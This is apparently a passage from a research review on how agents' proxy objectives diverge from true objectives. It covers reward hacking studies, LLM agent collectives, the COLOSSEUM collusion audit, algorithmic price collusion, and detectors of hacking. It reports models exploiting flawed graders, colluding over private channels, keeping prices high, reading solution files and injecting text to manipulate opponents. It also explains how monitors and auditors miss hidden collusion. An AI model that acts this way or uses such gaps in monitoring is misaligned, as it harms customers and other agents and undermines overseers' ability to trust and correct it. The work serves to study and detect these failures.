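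In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, but even the best combination of reward, data and size, at 32 billion parameters, had a hacking rate of 11.9%. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), by contrast, found that in its environment hacking appeared only in models large enough to predict what the flawed grader would accept. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking generally fell as models solved more problems, except that o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more on the ambiguous problems, of which there were only nine. Its results don't rule out that better models still hack as often on harder tasks.

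Training history may matter more than size. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement learning, including the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct but not the 7-billion version. After fine-tuning on data that included some examples of hacking, the models that had resisted all learned to hack within 100 steps. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across models, with the highest in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares that rate with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, from which R1-Zero was trained, and treats the difference as suggestive evidence that reinforcement learning encourages exploits. It does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because they mix different kinds of hacking and different opportunities to hack. That caution seems right,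 so a designer has to run the sweep on the model family and training method planned for release.

Reward hacking can fade during training and then return, so a short training run can mislead. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two models to write programs in a setting that allowed reward hacking. For about ten steps, the models tried to hack and failed. They then turned to solving the problems properly until around step 25, when they returned to hacking and succeeded. Both models followed this pattern across five random seeds. A designer who stopped at step 20 would have seen a model that had apparently given up hacking. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when hacking will take over by using a few reference runs to simulate how training reinforces each type of behaviour. It found that a higher hacking rate at the start did not necessarily mean an earlier takeover, so the first few steps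 alone are a poor guide.

### Group size in language-model populations

Research on group size has grown quickly since 2025, but most of it measures how collective behaviour changes and doesn't define a proxy or true objective. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring divergence, because it gives each agent its own payoff and also records the group's total.

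They instructed three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write either selfish or collective strategies for three games, and then turn the strategies into code. In the Public Goods game, players decide whether to pay into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. In the Collective Risk game, at least half the players must contribute for everyone to receive a benefit. In the Common Pool game, players harvest a resource that may run out. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users with higher payoffs. The table shows the population after 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 simulations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

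| Game | Users with the collective instruction, groups of 4 | Users with the collective instruction, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective Risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common Pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

If a user's own payoff is the proxy and total welfare is the true objective G, the two diverge here, because copying whatever earns more leads to a low total. A designer could have predicted part of this without a simulation, because a dollar paid into the public fund returns 50 cents to the payer in a group of four but only about 3 cents in a group of 64. The copying experiment used only those two group sizes, so it doesn't show where between them the outcome worsens. The results were also sensitive to how strongly users favoured higher payoffs, although larger groups carried more risk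 throughout.

A separate test without copying used groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents. Gemini's strategies for the Common Pool game did well in groups of four for every mixture of selfish and collective instructions. In groups of 64, they reached only 50% of the possible welfare even when every strategy came from the collective instruction. A test with four agents would have missed this failure, which was not caused by selfish users taking over.

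*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) covers the widest range of group sizes, up to about 10,000 agents. Pairs of agents each choose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't, and remember their last five interactions. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word in each of the 1,365 possible memory states, then drew choices from those probabilities. They tested four models and eleven pairs of words.

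Larger groups settled more reliably on one word. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs ended in "African" at four increasing group sizes. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay", so a trial with five agents would have suggested the wrong word for larger groups. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues call this collective misalignment, but they measure collective bias, because agents earn full points whichever word wins and the study defines no true objective. If a designer's G included neutrality between the words, those points would be a proxy that did not measure the harm.

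*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started its main experiments with 25 GPT-4o agents and varied how many were instructed to hold or abandon a particular value. The agents worked in factories, shared or stole resources, and died if they ran out. Survival changed abruptly when about 25% of agents had abandoned benevolence, and when about 75% emphasised power. These thresholds are rough because the study varied the share of agents in steps of 25 percentage points. The study measures whether a community survives, which could serve as a true objective, but it doesn't reward agents for pursuing a proxy, so it can't measure how far the two diverge.

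A group can also agree without its members influencing one another. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed copies of three small models on square grids of up to 1,225 agents. Each agent saw its four neighbours' answers and replied yes or no. De Nobili separated the neighbours' influence from the model's own preference for one answer. For Llama at the lowest temperature, the preference was 2.8 and the influence 0.35 per neighbour, a difference De Nobili describes as nearly an order of magnitude. Four neighbours together have an influence of 1.4, half the preference, so an agent whose neighbours all disagreed with its preferred answer would still give that answer about 94% of the time. This study, too, concerns collective behaviour and has no proxy.

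### When a small test can stand in for a large system

If agents ignore one another, a designer can predict a group's answers from those of a single agent. Neighbours had almost no influence on Phi-4-mini, one of De Nobili's models, at any temperature. Whether agents ignore one another depends on the task as well as the model. Mistral 7B followed its own preference on De Nobili's grids but responded strongly to its contacts in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* by Baumann and Starnini (2026).

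In that study, 1,000 agents on a network decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Baumann and Starnini first measured one agent's probability of sharing for each combination of accounts followed and accounts that had shared, using 200 queries per combination. They then predicted how far each post would spread and compared this with simulations in which a language model made every decision. The predictions were close, including those for the fraction of agents that had to share a post at the start for it to reach at least half the network.

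Extrapolation worked because the measurement covered everything that affected a decision. The agents had no memory, did not learn, and saw only the post and two numbers. Extrapolation failed when Baumann and Starnini simplified the measurement. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared a post at most 1% of the time, but one with 20 among 100 shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A prediction based only on the fraction of sharers would be the same for both agents. For a post about gun rights, averaging over agents with different numbers of contacts hid a jump on a sparse network, where starting with 1.6% of agents was enough for the post to reach about 73%.

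Errors matter most near such a jump. If each extra sharing link leads to 0.5 further links, a small error in the measured response roughly doubles by the end of the cascade. At 0.9 further links, it grows about tenfold. For a post about defunding the police, the averaged prediction was closer than the detailed one to the simulated population on two of the three networks. The detailed measurement took about two million queries per post, and the results cover one model, one prompt and four posts. Like the other studies of collective behaviour, this one has no true objective, but a designer could use the same method to predict behaviour and then calculate G.

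Agents that keep learning violate the central condition, as the rovers do when each one's partner comes to prefer A. The designer can still extrapolate from a known mechanism. Under the split-value proxy, the crowding threshold is 10 divided by the number of rovers. A designer who knows this rule can calculate, without running a simulation, that a hundred rovers would all crowd onto A only if B were worth less than 0.1. A curve fitted to results for two, three and four rovers is much less trustworthy if the designer doesn't know what produced those results.

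Results that stay stable as a group grows may still change at larger sizes. Flint and colleagues found that above a critical size, most populations behaved as a theory for infinitely large groups predicts, so doubling the population again would change little. But Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", became less likely to agree on any word once their group passed a certain size. If a system may grow after release, the designer therefore needs to test it at both its planned launch size and the largest size it could reach.

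## Testing whether groups of agents work against the objective

Checks that change one agent at a time can miss harmful joint changes, as well as the helpful ones in the left-right game. Suppose three rovers share a radio link to their base, and a schedule gives each one a turn. Each rover's proxy is the value of the data it sends, and G is the total value sent by all three. A rover that ignores the schedule alone interferes with everyone's transmissions, including its own, but two rovers that ignore it together can take turns with each other and crowd out the third.

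| Rovers ignoring the schedule | Sent by each rover that ignores it | Sent by each rover that follows it | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | – | 0 |

A rover that leaves the schedule alone lowers its proxy from 6 to 4, so following the schedule is an equilibrium. From any row, a change by one rover moves its proxy and G in the same direction, so even factoredness is 1, its maximum. But if two rovers leave the schedule together, each raises its proxy from 6 to 7 while G falls from 18 to 15.

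Game theorists have stricter tests for this. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) calls an equilibrium k-resilient if it withstands joint changes by any group of up to k players. The rovers' schedule is not 2-resilient. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of any size can raise every member's payoff by changing together. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) starts from this definition but concentrates on a variant that disregards deals whose members would gain by breaking them. The rovers' deal would still count, because a member that went back to the schedule alone would fall from 7 to 4.

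### Collusion as a loss on the intended objective

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, define collusion by what it costs the designer. Their framework audits teams of language models that are supposed to cooperate. A coalition of at least two agents is Δ-collusive, for a threshold Δ above 0, if:

G(reference outcome) − G(coalition's choices, baseline choices of everyone else) ≥ Δ

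Formally, the reference is the best possible outcome. Real teams seldom reach it, so in practice Nakamura and colleagues use the same team's outcome without collusion. With the schedule as the reference, the two rovers cause a loss of 18 − 15 = 3, so they are Δ-collusive for any threshold up to 3.

The inequality alone can't distinguish collusion from incompetence, since two rovers that misread the schedule would cause the same loss. It also misses a coalition that takes from the others without lowering the total. If the pair sent 8 each and the third rover sent 2, G would still be 18. Nakamura and colleagues therefore let the auditor replace G with another measure, such as the coalition's advantage over the other agents.

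An agent may also be only partly disloyal. The framework describes a coalition member as if it maximised a mixture:

(1 − λ) × G + λ × (hidden objective)

At λ = 0 the agent is loyal, and at λ = 1 it ignores G. Suppose the rovers' hidden objective is the sum of the pair's own proxies. Keeping to the schedule then scores 18 − 6λ and breaking it together scores 15 − λ, so the pair breaks it only if λ is above 0.6. A pair with λ = 0.5 behaves like a loyal one, so an auditor who looked only at its actions would find nothing wrong until the payoffs changed.

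The auditor uses λ to describe how strongly agents act on a hidden goal, but no model calculates it. Nakamura and colleagues call collusion unprompted when the prompt specifies a λ of 0 but the agents' behaviour suggests a higher value.

### An audit of nineteen models

COLOSSEUM presents each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each agent controls some of the choices, each choice has a finite list of options, and G is a sum of terms that each depend on a few choices. The auditor can therefore calculate what G would have been under other choices without rerunning the conversation. The agents talk for several rounds and then act, which avoids the difficulty of tracing delayed effects back to a coalition.

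The audit uses three environments. In Jira, named after the task-tracking software, each agent represents an engineer and claims at most one task. The score rewards finished and urgent tasks, subtracts costs that depend on each engineer's skills and free time, and penalises duplicate claims. In Hospital, departments schedule patients while a provisioner distributes supplies. In Meeting, agents choose time slots.

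Nakamura and colleagues tested whether agents would collude unprompted by giving two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the public one. They kept the prompts the same, with no hint of collusion. In a separate condition, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward.

The researchers measured actions by regret, which is the extra reward an agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the average regret of agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members. GPT-5.4 scored the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The table compares each condition with runs that had no private channel.

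| Result | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

The 57.89% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts any rise above zero. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would show a rise by chance, and at least 11 of the 19 would do so about a third of the time. The coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31 across the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are compatible with the channel having no effect on what the agents did. The channel did reliably change what they wrote, since the judge score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

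Even the change in the messages may partly reflect normal cooperation. In an unprompted exchange that Nakamura and colleagues print, one agent tells its partner which task it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates, as the designer would want. Under one of the judge's three scoring guides, mild coordination that could be normal cooperation scores a 2. A half-point rise may therefore show little more than that the pair had an extra place to coordinate.

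A follow-up on one model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives some evidence that agents collude in their actions without being prompted to. Over 50 paired runs, the private channel raised the model's coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues call the result exploratory. They chose this model because its advantage was high in the main experiment, so the estimate is probably too large.

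The wording of an auditor's instruction to collude also affects the result. In a test with Kimi-K2 agents, a plain request to maximise the coalition's reward increased the coalition's advantage more than prompts that urged deception and manipulation. An auditor who used only the second kind of prompt could underestimate the risk.

### Why neither actions nor messages are enough

The two measures can disagree in either direction.

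| | Messages suggest collusion | Messages look innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions favour the coalition | Direct collusion | Hidden collusion |
| Actions don't favour the coalition | Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" | No sign of collusion |

In collusion on paper, agents plan to collude but then choose actions that don't carry out the plan. The private channel results fit this description, since on average the judge score rose clearly, by 0.51, but coalition advantage did not rise reliably. When the prompt asked for collusion, Kimi-K2 agents also discussed their scheme but gained little from it. Nakamura and colleagues let the colluders act first, in case other agents had been taking the best tasks, but this brought no significant improvement, and the agents passed up better actions that were available to them.

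An auditor who only read messages would count these agents as successful colluders and exaggerate the present harm, though a more capable model might carry out the same plan. Measuring only actions would miss the plan. Across the nineteen models, changes in the two measures had a weak negative correlation (−0.24 without the instruction to collude) that was not statistically significant, so one measure can't replace the other.

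Measures of action can also disagree. In Hospital, coalitions that included the provisioner and were told to stay covert usually gained an advantage, while the regret of the whole system stayed at its normal level. In the three-rover example, G falls by 3 but the coalition advantage is zero. Once two rovers have captured the radio link, no rover can do better by changing alone, since a member would fall from 7 to 4 and the outsider from 1 to 0. Every rover's individual regret is therefore zero, and so is the coalition advantage. An auditor needs the loss on G to detect the rover coalition and the coalition advantage to detect the covert hospital coalition.

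The judge is imperfect but usable. Three people rated 36 transcripts under each of the judge's three scoring guides, and the judge agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual rater did. The raters agreed with each other less about attempts to manipulate other agents than about whether collusion had occurred.

The same set-up can test a remedy. Nakamura and colleagues had a language model read the private channel and report any scheming on the public board. In 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, this cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42.

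### Pricing agents

In a market, each seller's pricing agent uses its own profit as the proxy objective. Competition normally keeps profit roughly in line with customers' interests, because a seller that charges too much loses buyers to its competitor. Profit and customers' interests diverge if the agents learn to keep prices high.

Several of the experiments use the same simulated market, in which two sellers each pay 1 per unit. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller could gain in a single round by changing only its own price. A single owner of both firms would charge the monopoly price, about 1.92. With 100 potential customers, raising both prices from the competitive to the monopoly level increases total profit from 44.6 to 67.5 and lowers the customers' gain, the value they get beyond what they pay, from 71.5 to 32.7. The loss in COLOSSEUM's formula is 38.8 if G is the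 customers' gain alone, and about 16 if G also includes profit.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two Q-learning agents as sellers. Each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's prices. Nobody instructed the agents to collude, and they could not communicate. Their profits still reached 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning settings. If one agent cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, then both gradually returned to high prices. Collusion weakened with more sellers but remained substantial with three or four.

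Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone do not prove collusion, because the agents may have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. In an earlier simulation they discuss, agents with no memory also kept prices high, even though they could not have punished a rival for its past actions. Customers pay the same in either case, but more training may fix a failure to learn, while it is unlikely to stop agents from punishing each other. A designer can tell the two apart by forcing one agent to cut its price and watching how the other responds.

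Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average at middling settings, which made the danger seem remote. Language models avoid this delay because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) asked pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit and found prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds. When reminded that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, the agents still charged 1.69 on average, 15% above the competitive level. When given a prompt that emphasised profit instead, they charged more, in some runs above the monopoly level.

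Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive level, so the problem remained after two years of model development.

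Both firms in these markets usually run the same agent. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how similar the competing agents were, mostly using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
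|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion was fragile when sellers differed in patience, data or algorithm, but not when they differed in model size. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The rise to 36% with three sellers is surprising, but part of it may come from how it is measured. In the market that Fish and colleagues use, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 46% above it with three. The rows with matching agents are the relevant ones for a developer who plans to sell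 the same pricing agent to many firms.

Reading the agents' reasoning may not be a reliable safeguard. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models and scored their profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98, GPT-5 scored 0.56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.37. With three sellers, their scores fell to 0.36, 0.27 and 0.19. Most of the smaller open models priced so low that they earned less than the competitive profit.

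GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of which factors drove its prices, but those prices were still too high. An auditor looking for dishonest reasoning would have given GPT-5 a low priority. However, the paper's subtitle goes too far in claiming that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect" collusion, because the Claude models openly stated cooperative intentions and then priced accordingly. An auditor searching for such intentions would have found them. Lee and Park recommend auditing both prices and reasoning.

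Test results can also depend on how the agents are connected to the market, not just on the model and its prompt. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of connecting language models to a market in which the cheapest seller takes all the customers. Agents that set a price every round, after seeing the full history of their rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits, and periodically chose probabilities for different prices, moved towards the competitive level when they faced copies of themselves. A designer who tested one kind of connection and released the other could get the opposite result.

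The length of the test also matters. Older learning algorithms mostly reached competitive prices in the same market, but those that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to do so. A short trial would have ended while prices were still high, and a designer might have rejected a proxy that worked.

### Objections to the audits

In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, a private channel between two agents stands in for any private route that agents might find in deployment. Few designers would deliberately provide such a channel, but the researchers cite the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, in which agents used a message board that nobody had authorised. This answers the objection that the scenario is far-fetched. The researchers acknowledge that a private channel gives agents more capacity to communicate as well as secrecy, and that the experiment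 can't separate the two effects. A control group with a second public channel would help.

Whether agents agree to collude can also depend on how the offer is worded. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in competitive games a secret channel or secret strategic hints. Ten of twelve models accepted both at least 98% of the time, even though the offer described the tools as unfair to the other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every time. When the offer left out the language about unfairness, Claude accepted the channel in every trial and the hints in 49%, while Qwen accepted the channel in 58% and the hints in 90%. Claude had also refused fair tools that were open to every player, so its refusals do not show that it could tell fair help from unfair help. Refusal in one test is also poor evidence about behaviour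 elsewhere, since Claude was the most collusive pricing agent in Lee and Park's study, where nobody offered it anything secret.

Another objection is that the auditor must write down the true objective exactly. Nakamura and colleagues accept this requirement because they need it to calculate regret, and note that their tasks leave out memory and delayed outcomes. A written objective can easily be wrong. In Hospital, the formula for G adds 15 points for every unit of supplies that one hospital sends to another. Two hospitals could therefore raise G by swapping identical supplies, and the audit would count this as good teamwork. In pricing, the designer has to decide whether G includes the sellers' profit, which changes the loss caused by monopoly prices from 38.8 to about 16.

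Models may also recognise a test and behave better than they would after release. Nakamura and colleagues did not measure this. They respond that they modelled realistic work and used live, varied interactions rather than a fixed set of questions, both of which earlier research associates with less awareness of being tested. These choices reduce the problem by an unknown amount. In one exchange they print, an agent plans with "Milhouse" to prank a teacher, which a model could easily take for fiction.

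The audits also assume that the auditor knows who belongs to the coalition. A team of six has 15 possible pairs and 57 groups of two or more, and a team of thirty has 435 pairs and more than a billion groups. A designer who can't test them all could start with agents that control shared resources, because hospital coalitions achieved their aims more reliably when they included the provisioner. For each suspect pair, the designer can hold the other agents fixed, train the two together on the sum of their proxies, and measure how far G falls. For the three rovers, this test would reveal the loss of 3 that every check on a single rover missed.

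## Detecting divergence when the true objective cannot be measured

Factoredness, reward distance, full simulation and the collusion audits all require a value for the true objective, G. For some systems, no trustworthy value of G is available, even in testing. If a team of agents writes a long-range plan for a power grid, for example, nobody will know for decades how good the plan is, and the people who grade it may be impressed by qualities that don't make it better.

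*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which concerns models trained against an automatic checker, proves that monitoring the training record can't reveal whether rewarded responses are correct or hacks. The record contains the prompts, responses, checker's rewards and resulting policy changes. Suppose every rewarded response is correct in one possible world, while some are hacks in another. The checker gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training leaves the same record. A monitor that uses only this record must give the same result in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one of them. Raising alarms partly at random doesn't help, because the monitor's detection rate in the second world equals its false-alarm rate in the first.

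The same problem arises with the two rovers, since the log of a joint visit to A shows a proxy value of 10 for each rover whether or not the second visit adds to G. A detector therefore needs information from outside the log. The designer can supply a policy that people already trust, plant a loophole whose use is easy to check, or work out what the evaluation doesn't measure.

### Comparison with a trusted policy

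Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for detectors, called Polynomaly, from some of the policies they trained in their sweeps of agents' capability. A detector receives one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. It must then classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. One member of the team labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards. The benchmark leaves out ambiguous policies, which a designer couldn't do, so real use would be harder.

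The detectors let the unknown policy act, and compare at intervals what the two policies would do next from the same state. In the traffic tasks they do this every 10 steps over five runs of 270 steps, and in the pandemic task at every step over 32 runs of 200. Each policy assigns a probability to every available action. One measure of the gap between the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, is the Hellinger distance:

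Hellinger distance = ½ × sum over actions of (√P − √Q)²

It is 0 when the policies agree exactly and 1 when they would never choose the same action. The alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far each set of probabilities lies from the average of the two. The detector then combines all the gaps into one anomaly score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). A policy that differs from the trusted policy by 0.3 at every check has a mean of 0.3 and a range of 0. One that agrees with it at nine checks and differs by 0.9 at the tenth has a mean of 0.09 and a range of 0.9.

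The table gives each detector's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUROC of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
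| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, average speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The results range from 45% to 89%, and every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. Both mean-based detectors are close to chance on the best-known failure, in which cars stop on the ramp. Picking the best detector for each task would give at least 71% on every task, but a designer would need the true reward to identify it.

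These figures also rest on very few policies. In the first row, seven problematic and three acceptable policies make 21 pairs, and 81% means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. Each acceptable policy appears in a third of the pairs, so one doubtful label could change the result considerably. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. In the first row it is 0.82 for all three detectors, the same score a detector would get by flagging every policy.

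More policies would make the estimates firmer, but a good policy could still differ from the trusted one. Suppose the trusted policy sends each rover to A or B at random. Each rover in a team then differs from it by a Hellinger distance of 0.29, whether both rovers always go to A or always split up. The detector gives both teams the same anomaly score, although G is 10 when both go to A and 16 when they split up.

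*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examined this weakness in four small grid worlds. It compared a safe policy, a policy that hacked the proxy and a policy trained on the true reward, scoring each by its proxy return minus a weighted penalty for departing from the safe policy. For each of ten random seeds, the study checked whether any penalty weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two, and in many cases none did. A weight can work only if the hack departs further from the safe policy than the policy trained on the true reward does, by enough for the extra penalty to outweigh the hack's higher proxy return. For the rovers, the two departures are equal and the total proxy is 20 for the hack and 16 for the split, so no weight works. The study measured departure by how often policies visit states and take actions,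 as Laidlaw and colleagues do, so the weakness isn't limited to measures that compare actions alone.

Many later detectors use a model's internal representations. Wang and colleagues argue that fixing symptoms one at a time, such as long answers, is an endless task. They describe the Cluster Separation Index, which flags responses whose representations lie far outside the compact region established during the reward model's training. The index might also flag good answers of an unfamiliar kind.

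*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find exploits and another, the auditor, to recognise them from the reward model's representations. A response counts as a likely exploit if it scores higher on the proxy than the response people preferred, and if its higher score comes from different features than those that usually separate preferred responses from rejected ones. The method's outside information is a set of human preferences, and their coverage limits how well the auditor can perform.

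*IR³* (2026) infers from a model's behaviour the reward that would explain how it changed from its baseline during training. Its tests used five known reward models so that the inferred reward could be compared with the real one. Even a perfect reconstruction would recover only the proxy, so a person would still have to judge whether it rewards the right things.

Some detectors still need a measure of the true objective, G. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), the detector for specification gaming compares proxy reward with performance on G. Another detector flags anything above the 90th percentile of anomaly scores in the training data, so it would flag about a tenth of those data even if they contained no hacks. Most of these newer methods apply to language models, so ranking them against the Polynomaly detectors would require running both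 on the same tasks.

### Planted loopholes

Designers who can't recognise every hack can still detect when an agent uses a loophole they planted. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated file system to 21 text games. Every action passes through a program that records whether the agent used a planted loophole, so no person or model has to interpret what the agent did.

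Each of the 13 single-player games, which include Wordle and Sudoku, has a file that contains the solution. Five also have a bug that an agent can exploit. In the eight two-player games, which include Battleship and a blind auction, one player can find a file with the opponent's instructions and another that inserts text into what the opponent reads. Each model played three games in a row, five times per environment. The hack rate is the share of these three-game runs with at least one hack.

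| Model | Read the solution | Exploited the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Inserted text for opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 13.8% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
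| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 31.4% | 2.9% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% | 28.6% | 0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 26.5% | 2.9% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

The small rates are imprecise, since 2.9% is about one run in 35. The rates also include behavior other than cheating. The instructions told the agents to follow the rules of the game but didn't say whether other files were off limits, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by mistake. In some runs, though, the agent acknowledged a rule in its written reasoning just before breaking it.

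If a model uses a planted loophole, the designer learns, without measuring G, that it will take a shortcut when it finds one. A low rate of exploitation is much weaker evidence that a model will avoid shortcuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bugs least often but manipulated its opponent most often. Across the twelve models, the correlation between reading the solution and exploiting the bug is 0.01. Since a model's use of one planted loophole doesn't predict its use of another in the same set of games, it is unlikely to predict its use of a loophole that nobody has thought of. Planted loopholes are therefore better suited to ruling models out, or to comparing training methods on several loopholes at once.

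Hack rates also depend on the test conditions. They generally rose as Roth and colleagues made the games harder. Forbidding hacks in the instructions reduced them but didn't eliminate them, and warning a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect. In ten-game runs of Wordle, models often played several games before their first hack and then almost always hacked again. Testing agents on single, easy games would therefore underestimate how often they hack when they work on hard tasks and keep their memory.

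Roth and colleagues also cite *ImpossibleBench*, which alters programming tests so that no honest solution can pass. Any pass is therefore evidence of a hack. This method requires certainty that the task is impossible, but it doesn't require a planted file or a measure of G.

The two-player games test whether one agent will exploit another. Only one player has access to the file system, so the games don't test whether several agents would exploit a loophole together. A planted loophole also can't reveal the rovers' failure, because going to A is a legitimate move.

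### Detecting hacks from transcripts

A designer can look for hacks that nobody planted by having a language model read the agents' transcripts, but this is expensive for millions of transcripts. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model, with 14 million parameters, to do the same job on a laptop. The model maps each transcript to a point so that transcripts with similar outcomes lie close together, and a simple classifier then separates hacks from honest work. The team roughly estimates that checking a transcript this way costs about a millionth of a dollar in electricity, compared with about a cent using GPT-5.4.

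The transcripts came from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of command-line tasks whose checks can be cheated. On the full test set of 690 transcripts, the small model had an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83% of hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On the 442 transcripts that GPT-5.4 also judged, the small model scored 0.965 and caught 91%, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.951 and caught 71%.

The result depends heavily on what the agents write about their own work.

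| What the small model reads | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.947 | 83% |
| Actions and outputs only | 0.621 | 9% |
| Actions and outputs only, after training on these alone | 0.763 | 23% |

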